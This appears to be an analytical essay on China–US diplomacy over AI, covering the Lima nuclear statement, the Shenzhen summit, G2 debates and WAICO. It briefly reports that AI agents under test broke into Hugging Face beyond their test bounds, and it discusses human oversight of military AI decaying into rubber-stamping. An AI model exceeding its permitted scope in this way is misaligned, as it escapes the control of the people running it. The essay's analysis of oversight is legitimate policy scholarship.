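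By May 2026, the nuclear questions that would require larger concessions were still not open to negotiation. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) reported that American negotiators wanted to talk about the growth in Chinese warheads, but predicted that the leaders would not. It suggested that they instead tell each other how they thought AI might escalate a nuclear crisis. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) focuses on advanced chips, calling them the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity", which makes sense because chips, unlike command software, can be counted.

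The Lima statement is a usable first draft for stricter limits, but it is poor evidence that either government would accept them. Verification matters more than how little the first promise required. If someone found a way to verify a limit on AI in warning systems, the Lima statement would be a good text to add that limit to.

### "Human control" over systems that never stop

The phrase "human control" has also come to cover more. The Lima statement applied it to the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sun's English summary refers to nuclear weapons themselves being "always under human control", which is broader because controlling a weapon also includes setting its alert level or patrol route. Stan reported that by September 2026 Xi was applying the phrase to AI as a whole. The following week, China Economic Net's commentary *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) ("Jointly promoting the healthy and orderly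 development of AI worldwide") described being "controlled by people" and "serving people" as the technology's fundamental purpose.

A nuclear launch is a single event, and it is clear who may order it. A program that guards a network or directs a swarm of drones acts continuously. Suppose an officer oversees a system that proposes a target every 20 seconds, and needs two minutes to check each one properly. In an hour the system proposes 180 targets and the officer can check 30. If the officer approves all 180 anyway, a human will have taken part in every strike, but at least 150 of the targets will not have been properly checked.

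Ding and Jiang think this has already happened. They cite operators of Lavender, a program Israel used to select targets in Gaza, who said they did almost nothing except approve its choices. They expect the same with nuclear weapons. Washington promises to keep a "human in the loop", a person who must confirm any decision to launch, but they argue that this person will inevitably rely on the machine. War is getting faster, and they cite a report that a team at Carnegie Mellon University had cut the time for one kind of military decision from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. People also forgive a machine's errors more easily than a colleague's betrayal, and tend to stop checking a system once it has become routine.

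They direct this argument at the United States, but it would apply equally to a Chinese officer using the warning and command systems that they want China to improve.

Qi reaches a similar view for different reasons. He writes that both countries face a harder problem than who controls the button, because AI is "embedded" at many points in chains of people and machines, and each government has to manage that whole system. He fears that fighting could move too fast for commanders to keep up, or tempt them to escalate a small incident. To make the nuclear balance more stable, he would add a mutual pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. That would be a much bigger concession for Washington than anything in the Lima statement, because the United States has always kept the option of using them first.

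A recent American mistake shows that a person in the chain can catch an AI error but can also pass it on. According to CCTV's account of a CNN report from September, American forces on patrol prepared to intercept a merchant ship that their intelligence had identified as carrying nuclear material. Just before they acted, officers checked the intelligence again and found that an analyst had produced it with a chatbot, which had got the cargo wrong. The second check prevented the boarding. The officers had time for it because a merchant ship is slow, but a crew defending against incoming missiles would not.

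People have to control continuously acting systems mostly in advance, by limiting where and when they operate and what kind of target they can attack, and by making sure they can be switched off. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which Qi describes, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" and requires senior officials to review some weapons before development and again before use. Qi proposes a minimum rule for all countries that certain AI-enabled weapons may operate only under specified conditions and in specified ways. This is a workable meaning of human control, but it differs from the one in the Lima statement, and negotiators would have to write it almost from scratch.

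Control over AI in general is a different problem again. The Lima statement is a precedent about who gives an order, so it does not help with a system that exceeds its orders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, people had decided to run the test, so by the statement's logic a human had made the decision, but they failed to keep the agents within the test.

### Continuity and credit

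After Xi and Trump met in Busan in October 2025, both governments said they would continue mutually beneficial cooperation on AI. Sun takes this as evidence of continuity and infers that both Democrats and Republicans see a need to keep dealing with China on AI. He may be right, but those statements did not renew the Lima statement's sentence on nuclear weapons.

According to the Fudan account, observers had read the Lima statement as a signal that the AI dialogue could extend to strategic matters, but after Trump took office in 2025 the second round never made it onto the agenda, and the dialogue came to "a standstill".

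Both countries probably still follow the principle of human control. Ding and Jiang trace the American commitment to a human in the loop to the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review, so Washington held it before Lima and had its own reasons to keep it. The dialogue, which took work to maintain, lapsed. Because each side would have followed the principle anyway, its survival is weak evidence of whether a president keeps a predecessor's commitments.

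Sullivan presented the Lima statement as evidence of responsible conduct before Chinese writers did. He told reporters in Lima that it reflected how the two rivals could work "on a responsible basis", Free Malaysia Today reported. Sun ends his essay by saying that early steps would show the responsibility of major powers to lead by example. In nearly the same words, China Economic Net says the new dialogue can offer the world "a major-country example" (大国示范).

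Both governments deserve a little credit, since Washington was first to state the principle publicly and Beijing later accepted it. But it is odd to call the statement an example when Britain and France had already made the same promise, and when neither leader was addressing larger nuclear dangers. Washington was planning Golden Dome, a missile defence that Chatham House warned could fuel a new arms race, and Beijing was still adding warheads.

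CCTV also uses the Lima statement to criticise the United States. Its programme recalls the pledge of prudence, then turns to military AI with two American examples, the misidentified ship and a memorandum in which Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered a shift to "AI-first" warfare. Both are fair subjects for criticism, but China is also building AI into its forces, and these examples don't show whether Beijing has kept its half of the pledge.

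### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

The first real test of the precedent came when Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". He added that it should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

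If he was right, this went far beyond Lima, extending from nuclear launches to war in general. It also went beyond Bessent's own description in May, when he presented the talks mainly as a way to keep powerful models from terrorists and criminals. The Fudan scholars noted at the time that this focus moved the talks away from military competition between the two states.

VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reported the following week that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. The available accounts come from different people and differ in what they cover.

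| Who | What the account contains | Military decisions? | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Bessent, via The Straits Times | Humans involved in military decisions, no autonomy in major actions | Yes | Television interview |
| Donald Trump, via 張 | Both leaders favour at least some minimal limits | Not specified | Interview with NBC |
| Xinhua, via Rediff | The two countries should keep AI under human control | Not specified | Official summary |

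In *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* ("Trump: I discussed AI with President Xi, and we agreed that some limits are good"), on the Hong Kong site HK01, 張 (2026) reports that when NBC asked Trump what the minimum limits were, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions. Xinhua's summary, as quoted by Rediff (2026), includes only Xi's call to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi was describing what he wanted, and his words could apply to chatbots as well as missiles.

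It is safe to say that the leaders discussed AI, that Xi called for human control over it, and that Trump accepted that there should be some limits. A member of Trump's cabinet has also said in public that a human must take part in launching any major military operation, and Chinese diplomats can hold Washington to that. The evidence is too thin to say that China has agreed to keep humans in military decisions, because only Bessent has reported it, and as Treasury secretary he does not run the armed forces.

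Bessent may have heard Xi's general remark about human control and given it a military meaning, or Xi may have agreed to more than Beijing wants to publish. Trump's admission that nobody defined anything makes the first explanation somewhat more likely. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published the nuclear sentence on the day of the meeting, in nearly identical words.

Bessent's wording is also loose. He first spoke of "any" military decision, then only of "major" actions and operations. His word "involved" is weaker than the "control" that Xi and Biden affirmed, since the officer who approves 180 targets an hour is still involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or who would monitor it, and that they still have to decide which operations count as major. Sun had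 wanted Track II scholars to work out definitions before the principle spread to other weapons, but by Bessent's account the leaders extended it in Shenzhen without any.

Both armies would give up some speed by keeping this promise. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to decide and act faster than its enemies. Ding and Jiang likewise write that speed in sensing, deciding and acting will do much to determine who wins future wars. An army that pauses for a person to think would therefore want to be sure that its opponent was pausing too. Liao fears that commanders under pressure will follow the machine unless governments first define which decisions people must make.

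The Shenzhen meeting gives Sun some support, because a president from the other party returned to the idea of human control with the same Chinese leader two years after Lima. But neither the remarks by Bessent that Reuters reported nor the Xinhua sentence mentioned the Lima statement, so it is unclear whether anyone in the room treated it as a precedent.

Chinese specialists seem to have said little publicly about Bessent's claim since then. They have good reason to wait, because a scholar who confirmed a military commitment that Xinhua hadn't reported would be speaking before Xi had done so publicly. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson could easily confirm or correct Bessent's claim, much as a spokesperson filled the gaps in Beijing's first account of Lima within hours.

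## How can a state that opposes hegemony claim a special duty alongside the United States?

Whatever Xi and Trump agreed about human control in Shenzhen, they agreed it bilaterally, and other governments learned of it from an American television interview. Three days earlier, Mao Ning of the Chinese Foreign Ministry had told reporters that AI is "a shared asset of humanity" and that nobody should be "forming exclusive groupings" around it. She was responding to a pact the United States had just signed with nine partners, according to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026), an article in The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to Beijing.

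Chinese officials say that all states are equal, that the United Nations is the main channel for governing AI, and that no small group of countries should set the rules. Yet they also say that China and the United States have a special responsibility, which singles out two states for their power.

Opposing hegemony and claiming a special duty don't strictly contradict each other, because equality between states concerns rights and the special responsibility is, on its face, only a duty. If a passenger falls ill on a flight, the only doctor on board has a duty that nobody else has, though she has no more rights than the other passengers. But some authority soon comes with the duty. She tells people to move, and the pilot may divert the plane on her advice. The other passengers accept her authority because they can see that she is helping and because it ends when the plane lands.

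The Chinese position becomes inconsistent only if China and the United States can't do their duty without deciding things for other states, or if the duty brings them a lasting rank that other states lack. Hedley Bull, who thought that great powers have special rights along with special duties, would have expected both conditions to hold.

### What Beijing teaches about equality

Chinese leaders have long defined hegemony by a state's conduct rather than its strength. In April 1974 Deng Xiaoping told the UN General Assembly that a superpower was an imperialist country that subjected others to aggression, interference and control. He said that if China ever behaved that way, the people of the world should oppose it. On this definition, a powerful state is not a hegemon unless it dominates others, so Beijing can call China a major country and still condemn hegemony.

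Xinhua's *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023) accuses the United States of hegemony under five headings, one of them "Technological Hegemony -- Monopoly and Suppression". It says Washington stretches the concept of national security, abuses export controls and imposes rules that serve its own interests. It also objects to "exclusive clubs" such as the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of English-speaking countries, and AUKUS, a defence pact with Britain and Australia. Since these complaints are about coercion and exclusion, China and the United States could by the same test hold talks on AI without becoming hegemons, as long as they forced nothing on anyone.

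Xi applied the doctrine to AI in October 2023, when he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. In it, the Chinese government declared that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress, and supported discussion within the UN of a new international institution for AI. But it also asked all countries, and major countries in particular, to be prudent and responsible with military AI. So the Chinese doctrine of equality has put an extra duty on strong states from the beginning, at least on weapons.

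China's State Council Information Office restated the doctrine in June 2026 in a white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*. It described states "large or small, strong or weak, developed or developing" as equal members of the international community, and asked major countries to "lead by example" instead of using their strength to dominate others. The paper also includes the sentence "Global governance cannot be dominated by a select few developed nations." Read literally, this doesn't apply to China, which the same paper calls the largest developing country. The narrow wording may be unintentional, because the paper elsewhere opposes "dominance by a few countries" of any kind.

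In June, Mao Ning stated the principle for AI, saying that it is "not the exclusive domain of major countries" (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026). She was answering a reporter's question about Western claims that the AI race had become a contest between China and the United States (Zhao, *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*, 2026). Seventeen days before that, her colleague Guo Jiakun had called the two countries the "two major AI powers". Both statements can be true, since many countries use AI and very few build the most powerful systems, but Guo's argument depends on a view of the world that Mao was rejecting.

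### The Shanghai speech and the new organisation

Xi gave the fullest statement of the doctrine for AI in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and called for a global framework with broad consensus and an important role for the United Nations. He also warned against a "new historical injustice in AI", meaning that poorer countries might miss this technology as they had missed earlier ones. Like Mao in June, he was speaking for countries that do not lead in AI, and the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand were in the audience.

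Xi called China a "responsible major country" once in the speech, in a passage about supplying public goods to the world. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI application centres with six international groupings, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. He mentioned the United States only as the place where scholars proposed the idea of artificial intelligence 70 years earlier, and he left out the talks he and Trump had agreed on in May. Ten weeks later, on the White House lawn, he spoke of two leading nations with a capability and a responsibility. He adjusted the doctrine to his audience, as most politicians would.

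The day before the Shanghai speech, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement that founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The agreement establishes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that is based in Shanghai and follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China first proposed the organization a year earlier but failed to win formal approval then, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African states and twelve Asian ones. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

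António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the signing, but WAICO is outside the UN. In 2023 Beijing backed an institution within the UN framework, and in its June white paper it urged countries to uphold the UN-centred system "instead of reinventing the wheel". Setting up WAICO shows that Beijing will build institutions outside the UN when the UN moves too slowly for it. This holds even if, as a defender could say, WAICO mainly helps countries use AI and no UN agency was doing this on the same scale.

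Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI, gave the most demanding version of the doctrine in August, in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (2026). Sun called the UN the main channel and asked for "inclusive and equal participation, decision-making and benefits". Two governments that meet alone can consult everyone first and share the benefits afterwards, but they can't give everyone an equal part in the decision.

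### Unequal duties that fall on others

In other fields, China has accepted for decades that states have unequal duties. On nuclear weapons and climate, its preferred formula gives other countries the heavier share.

The UN General Assembly agreed in 1978 that all nuclear-armed states, especially those with the most important arsenals, bear a special responsibility for nuclear disarmament. Chinese diplomats developed this into the standard position that the states with the largest arsenals, the United States and Russia, have "special and primary responsibilities" and should make deep cuts before other states join in. In July 2020, when the first Trump administration wanted China in its arms talks with Russia, the Chinese arms control official Fu Cong said that China would gladly join the next day if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. In August 2025, after Trump again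 suggested including China, Guo Jiakun called the idea neither reasonable nor realistic.

This is convenient for Beijing, but the United States did have about seven nuclear warheads for every Chinese one, according to estimates for early 2024.

The UN climate convention of 1992 gives states "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every state must act and developed states must take the lead. The Rio Declaration of the same year gives two reasons for the developed countries' special responsibility: the pressure their societies put on the environment, and the technology and money they have. China counts as a developing country under the convention, although it has emitted more carbon dioxide each year than any other country since about 2006. The State Council Information Office's white paper still tells developed countries to pay the climate finance they promised and not to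 evade their responsibilities "under any pretext". China also gives climate aid to poorer countries, but treats this as voluntary.

The table compares these formulas with the UN Charter and with the claim about AI.

| Field | Who has the heavier duty | Ground for it | Who agreed to it | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace and security | The Security Council, with five permanent members | Standing among the victors of 1945 | UN members, through the Charter | Among those with the heavier duty |
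| Nuclear disarmament | States with the largest arsenals | Size of arsenal | The General Assembly, in 1978 | Outside, by its own reading |
| Climate | Developed countries | Past emissions, wealth and technology | Nearly all states, through the 1992 convention | Outside, as a developing country |
| AI risk | China and the United States | Capability | No agreed text | Among those with the heavier duty |

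Xi chose to place China among the countries with heavier responsibilities for AI, which gives up the defence that others should go first, or at least makes it harder to use. China could have kept that defence by citing investment. On Stanford's figures for 2025, American private investment in AI was roughly 23 times China's, a wider gap than the one in warheads. But American developers produced only about 1.7 times as many notable models, which a Chinese diplomat could cite to support Xi's choice.

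Xi tied responsibility to capability, without mentioning fault or history, and that argument could be used against China on other issues. If capability is enough in AI, a negotiator from a Pacific island state could ask why it isn't enough in climate finance, since China now has the world's second-largest economy and makes most of the world's solar panels. China has moved a little in this direction on trade. In the white paper, it repeats a promise not to seek "new special and differential treatment" at the World Trade Organization, meaning the exemptions that developing members can claim. The promise does not affect the exemptions China already has.

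How much China has to give up also depends on what the duty requires. Under the nuclear formula, the leading states should destroy weapons, while under the AI claim they have so far been expected only to talk and to keep their own systems under control. If the talks ever turned to limits on computing power, Chinese negotiators would have good reason to return to the nuclear formula and say that the country with the most chips should cut first. Some Chinese observers made a similar argument about Anthropic's Mythos model when they said that Washington should deal with its own problems first. Xi has accepted the heavier duty, but only the part that requires little of China.

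The last difference concerns consent. Nearly every state accepted the climate formula, and the UN's members agreed to the Charter and to the 1978 wording. The claim about AI comes mainly from officials and scholars in China, one of the two countries it names. If other states recognised in a General Assembly resolution that the leading AI countries have a special responsibility, they would give the acceptance that Bull thought such a role needs, and could also say what they expect in return.

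### From "baseless" to Busan

Beijing's distrust of management by two powers is older than the term G2. When Washington, Moscow and London agreed in 1963 to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the Chinese government denounced the treaty as a fraud meant to protect their nuclear monopoly. China tested its first bomb the following year and stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. The Chinese government saw hegemony in an agreement that now looks like a model of how rivals can restrain a dangerous technology. A government without advanced AI could see a Chinese–American rule on who may release powerful models the same way.

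The American economist C. Fred Bergsten proposed a "G2" in the mid-2000s, and Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's former national security adviser, argued for something similar in Beijing in January 2009. The global financial crisis made the idea attractive, since China was still growing quickly while Western banks needed rescuing. In Prague that May, Premier Wen Jiabao said the idea that China and the United States would manage the world was baseless and wrong. Some Europeans worried more about Europe's own standing. David Miliband, then Britain's foreign secretary, said Europe could become a third power alongside China and the United States if it learned to speak with one voice.

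Wen gave Barack Obama three reasons for rejecting a G2 when they met in Beijing on 18 November 2009. He said that China was still a developing country with a long way to go, that it followed an independent foreign policy and would not ally itself with any country or bloc, and that all countries should decide global issues together, without one or two dictating to the rest. He added that cooperation between China and the United States could still play a unique role.

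The day before, Obama and President Hu Jintao had published a joint statement offering, among much else, to work together for peace and stability in South Asia. India was the country most affected, and its foreign ministry replied at once that India's dealings with Pakistan needed no third country. In the same week, then, Beijing had rejected the label but accepted some of what it stood for.

Trump revived the "G2" label on 30 October 2025, when he posted "THE G2 WILL BE CONVENING SHORTLY!" just before meeting Xi in Busan. He used the term again afterwards. At the meeting, Xi told him that the two countries could jointly shoulder their responsibility as major countries. Trump's term describes a body with two members, but Xi did not say that only these two countries had this responsibility. Scott Bessent used a similar label for AI in May 2026, when he told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers"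 were going to start talking.

Of Wen's three reasons, the one about development fits AI poorly, since Xi now describes China as a leading nation in the field. The one about independence still holds, because rivals can talk without becoming allies. The third, that all countries should decide global issues together, is now under strain.

Xi met Trump and Putin at the Shenzhen summit, which Mao Ning described as the first face-to-face meeting of the three countries' heads of state. Because Russia took part, "G2" is the wrong word for the summit, but Xi was still addressing a small group of powerful countries when he spoke there of major countries' special responsibilities.

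### Duties without privileges

In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua rejected the G2 charge, writing that cooperation between the two countries on AI "is not intended to construct any form of a 'G2' model" and reflects responsibilities that come from their capabilities. The following week, Guo Jiakun said the two AI powers should cooperate so that the technology serves "the common good of the international community", according to CGTN's *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On this account, the two countries take on extra duties without gaining extra rights.

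Sun is credible about the intention, but the work will bring some privileges even if nobody seeks them, including that of writing the first draft. Sun proposes that China and the United States agree on principles and then persuade other states and the UN to adopt them. He wants their methods for sorting AI risks to be "acceptable to a broader range of countries", but countries that accept a text have less influence on it than the countries that wrote it. China has experienced this itself. In Seoul, it refused to endorse a document whose wording others had largely settled.

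The other privilege is earlier information. If an AI agent built on a Chinese company's model malfunctioned and began to corrupt payment systems in several countries, including the United States and Vietnam, the September agreement would let Beijing warn Washington through the incident channel within hours. Vietnam has signed the WAICO agreement, but the Foreign Ministry's summary of it mentions no duty to warn members. A Vietnamese bank might therefore hear of the danger after an American one, through no fault of its own. Beijing and Washington could fix this with very little effort by promising to pass urgent warnings on to any country at risk.

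A Chinese promise to seek no privileges also binds only China. In May, according to Fudan University's account of a Reuters interview, Bessent said that the United States would put its own "best practices" and "values" on AI models and then "roll those out to the world". The Fudan writers take this as a plan to win the contest over international norms. If they are right, China is in talks with a government that wants the privilege China promises not to seek.

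Bessent's language had changed by November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, paraphrases him as telling the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that the two sides should show how two major countries can combine competition with "responsible leadership". He had adopted Beijing's phrase "major countries" and paired it with "leadership", the word Wang Yi had asked people in 2017 to replace with "responsibility".

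### A path and a main channel

On 28 September 2026, a few days after the two governments agreed on the China–US AI Dialogue, a correspondent from the Turkish news agency Anadolu told Guo Jiakun that the new mechanism looked closer to the model Washington favoured. The correspondent asked whether it marked a shift in China's position and whether two countries could provide a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide.

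Guo answered that China had always taken part in AI governance with a "constructive and responsible attitude" and that the UN should be the main channel. He said China was at the same time willing to keep talking to the United States. According to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), he called the dialogue "an important pathway" towards AI for good and an inherent part of a stable relationship with Washington. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* gives nearly the same wording.

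Guo didn't say outright whether the position had shifted, but the record supports him if he meant that it hadn't. Chinese officials had already told the Americans at a bilateral meeting in Geneva in May 2024 that the UN should be the main channel. Guo also didn't address whether bilateral talks were sufficient. His answer implies that they aren't, because they can't be if the UN is the main channel, but he didn't want to say so openly a few days after a summit.

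Climate diplomacy is one case in which talks between the two countries produced results. In November 2014, Obama and Xi announced in Beijing what each country would do about its own emissions. They also agreed to add a phrase to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", so that responsibilities would differ "in light of different national circumstances". The phrase let China accept commitments without giving up its status as a developing country. A UN conference in Lima adopted it the next month, and it went into the Paris Agreement a year later.

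An earlier attempt, at the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009, went badly. In the last hours, the United States drafted an accord with China, India, Brazil and South Africa and presented it to the other countries. Several, including Venezuela, Bolivia, Sudan and Tuvalu, protested that a small group had written it without their knowledge. The conference "took note" of the text but did not adopt it.

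In 2014 each government made promises about its own conduct and left the rest to the UN, whereas in 2009 a small group wrote terms for everybody.

The incident channel resembles the 2014 announcement because each government promises only to warn the other about incidents on its own side. A joint standard for testing models that every country then had to meet would be closer to Copenhagen.

The larger weakness in Guo's answer is that the United States rejects the global governance that the talks are meant to lead to. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on AI and a Chinese one, and each government backed the other's. Washington has since turned against governing AI through the UN. When the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025, not every country was in favour, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, and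 the United States had opposed it at a Security Council debate the day before. Trump rejected any global mechanism a year later.

China can still take what it learns from Washington to the UN on its own. But the climate talks led to a UN agreement because both governments wanted one, and even then the United States left the Paris Agreement twice under Trump. For now, the China–US AI Dialogue leads mainly to more meetings between the two countries, which may be worthwhile but are not a "pathway" to a UN agreement.

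### Cai Cuihong's three principles

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has tried hardest to write the equality of other states into the terms of the talks. She starts from a paradox, that the harder each country seeks security through a technological lead, the more insecure both may become. She then sets out three principles for cooperation, which *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises:

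- **Reciprocity:** both sides exchange reports of safety incidents, methods for evaluating models and ways of detecting deepfakes, and neither folds the other into rules it wrote alone.
- **Bounded scope:** the talks keep to a few high-risk subjects, such as cyberattacks, loss of control and nuclear command.
- **Openness:** global governance of AI must include the Global South and can't become a closed club of a few technological powers.

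Reciprocity protects China from the United States but does not protect other countries, although the reasoning behind it applies to them too. If China may refuse a framework that Washington defined alone, Indonesia may refuse one that Washington and Beijing defined together. Limiting the scope of the talks also helps third countries, because the fewer subjects the two governments settle, the less they decide for others.

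Openness is the hardest to satisfy, because only China and the United States take part in the dialogue. Beijing's practical answer is a second venue. It discusses dangerous systems with Washington and offers WAICO members training, applications and weather warnings. This division is sensible in some ways, since Togo, for example, has no frontier laboratory to inspect. However, it gives the Global South a say over assistance but little over dangerous systems, even though an uncontrolled system could harm people in Togo as easily as in the United States. Xue Lan's case for Chinese leadership has the same gap.

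WAICO may itself be one of the exclusive groupings that Mao Ning condemns. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, sees it as China's answer to Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*). Pax Silica was also the framework for the San Francisco declaration that Mao criticised in November. Tseng lists Washington's nine partners in it as Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. None of them is among the WAICO members that Chinese officials and the press have named.

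The two groups differ in purpose, though, and the Chinese case is reasonably good on this point. The San Francisco signatories promised to keep sensitive technology away from "hostile actors", so their pact is partly meant to exclude others. WAICO's stated aim is to spread AI, and five more countries joined within about two weeks of its founding. Its members mostly come from one side of a rivalry, but it isn't a closed club, because any government can join.

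### The claim to equal rank

Critics suspect that Beijing claims the duty to gain status. If Washington agrees that the two countries share a special responsibility for AI, it also accepts China as a peer, a status Japan, India and the European Union would not share. American scholars raised the same objection to Xi's earlier phrase about a new type of major-country relations. Andrew Erickson and Adam Liff argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2014 that if Washington adopted the slogan, it would appear to grant China the standing it wanted and would unsettle American allies in Asia.

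Some Chinese commentary on AI supports the suspicion. After the May summit, three research assistants at Fudan University's AI governance centre wrote that the United States had acknowledged China, publicly and for the first time, as a peer "capable of standing on equal footing". This reads a lot into Bessent's remark about two AI superpowers, since he also said that the Chinese were "substantially behind us" and that the United States was able to talk because it was ahead. Junior scholars don't speak for the government, but these three counted recognition among the summit's results before the two sides had agreed on any safety measure.

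The Chinese reply begins with Sun's point that capability is a fact and needs no one's permission, so China would be a leading AI country even if Xi had never called it one. Chinese officials can add that they want equality with Washington because they want it for everyone, and that a demand for "respect, fairness and reciprocity" is the opposite of hegemony. The white paper partly supports them, since it calls for reforming the existing system and says the system doesn't need to be replaced.

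This argument answers the charge of hegemony better than the charge of status-seeking. A state can want the strongest power to treat it as an equal and still care how smaller states fare, but the two aims conflict when someone has to give up a seat in the talks or share a secret. Both motives would lead to much of the same behaviour, including holding the talks, but they differ over third countries. A government that cared mainly about the duty would be glad to share warnings and drafts with states outside the talks, while one that cared mainly about rank would prefer to keep the group small. Neither Beijing nor Washington has yet said which countries, if any, will be told what passes through the incident channel.

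Governments in the Global South have said little that others can check. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand and the UN Secretary-General praised China in Shanghai for "demonstrating the responsibility of a major country". The ministry summarized the four speeches in one paragraph, using its own vocabulary, so the passage is poor evidence of what any of the speakers thinks. It does include the view that all countries should share and govern AI, which fits WAICO better than a two-country dialogue.

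China has also faced criticism that it is "pulling up the ladder" on other countries of the Global South. When a Xinhua reporter asked about such comments at a Foreign Ministry briefing on 9 September 2026, spokesperson Mao Ning replied that China had been "building up ladders" for these countries, with affordable equipment and shared expertise (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*, 2026). The question concerned development in general. Because Xinhua is a state news agency, its question suggests that officials thought the criticism needed an answer.

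European writers have concentrated on whether China will pay for the role it describes. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) describes the June white paper as balancing global ambition against financial restraint. Maciej Gaca, of the Centre for International Relations in Poland, accepts much of Beijing's diagnosis, including that developing countries have too little representation and that sanctions and tariffs are replacing predictable rules, but he also criticizes the paper. The promises Xi made about AI in Shanghai are specific enough to check. If China trains 5,000 people from developing countries by 2031 and the warning system reaches 30 countries, it will have kept its promises to the Global South, whatever becomes of its talks with Washington.

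## Has the claim changed what either government does?

It is hard to tell whether talk of responsibility has changed what Beijing and Washington do about AI, because a government can describe something it wanted to do anyway as a duty. The most useful evidence comes from actions that required a government to give something up or that departed from its earlier practice.

### Twenty-two months without talks

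After Xi and Biden met in Lima in November 2024, the two governments held no formal talks on AI risk for 22 months. This is evidence against the claim having influenced them, because the grounds for a duty to talk grew stronger in that time. China and the United States stayed ahead of everyone else, and their models became much more capable. Chinese scholars had already published the argument.

The change of president in Washington explains much of the silence, and Beijing can fairly say it could not hold a dialogue alone. But the Chinese calls for cooperation early in 2026 came from Fu Ying and Zhao Hai, neither of whom spoke for the government.

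Xi and Trump dealt mostly with trade when they met in Busan on 30 October 2025. China suspended new controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. The United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Both suspensions were to last a year. The Chinese readout listed AI among promising subjects for cooperation, alongside illegal migration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious disease. Beijing had listed AI with similar subjects after the Woodside summit in 2023.

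The agreement of May 2026 to hold a dialogue was therefore the first real change, though the two sides did not meet for another four months. In the meantime, Scott Bessent kept warning about China. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September he told an event hosted by Breitbart, a right-wing news site, that if China pulled away on AI "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*). Twelve days later he led the American side in the first exchange.

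### A trade meeting with AI on the agenda

The exchange took place in New York on Sunday 20 September. Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, for trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the trade talks and mentions AI only in its last sentence, without detail.

Diplomats and White House staff ran the Geneva meeting in May 2024, with support from technology agencies. In 2026 a vice-premier and a cabinet secretary took over, which moved the AI talks to higher-ranking officials who also bargain over tariffs. These officials can get a decision from their presidents quickly, which the Geneva delegates apparently couldn't. They are also the most likely to treat a safety measure as something to trade.

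The most concrete result was the incident channel. Bessent concentrated on it at the New York talks (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), where the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Chinese scholars had suggested similar measures, and Qi Haotian had done so in some detail. But this proposal came from Washington, which talks less about responsibility than Beijing does, and it is the strongest evidence that the American government wanted more from the talks than a good atmosphere.

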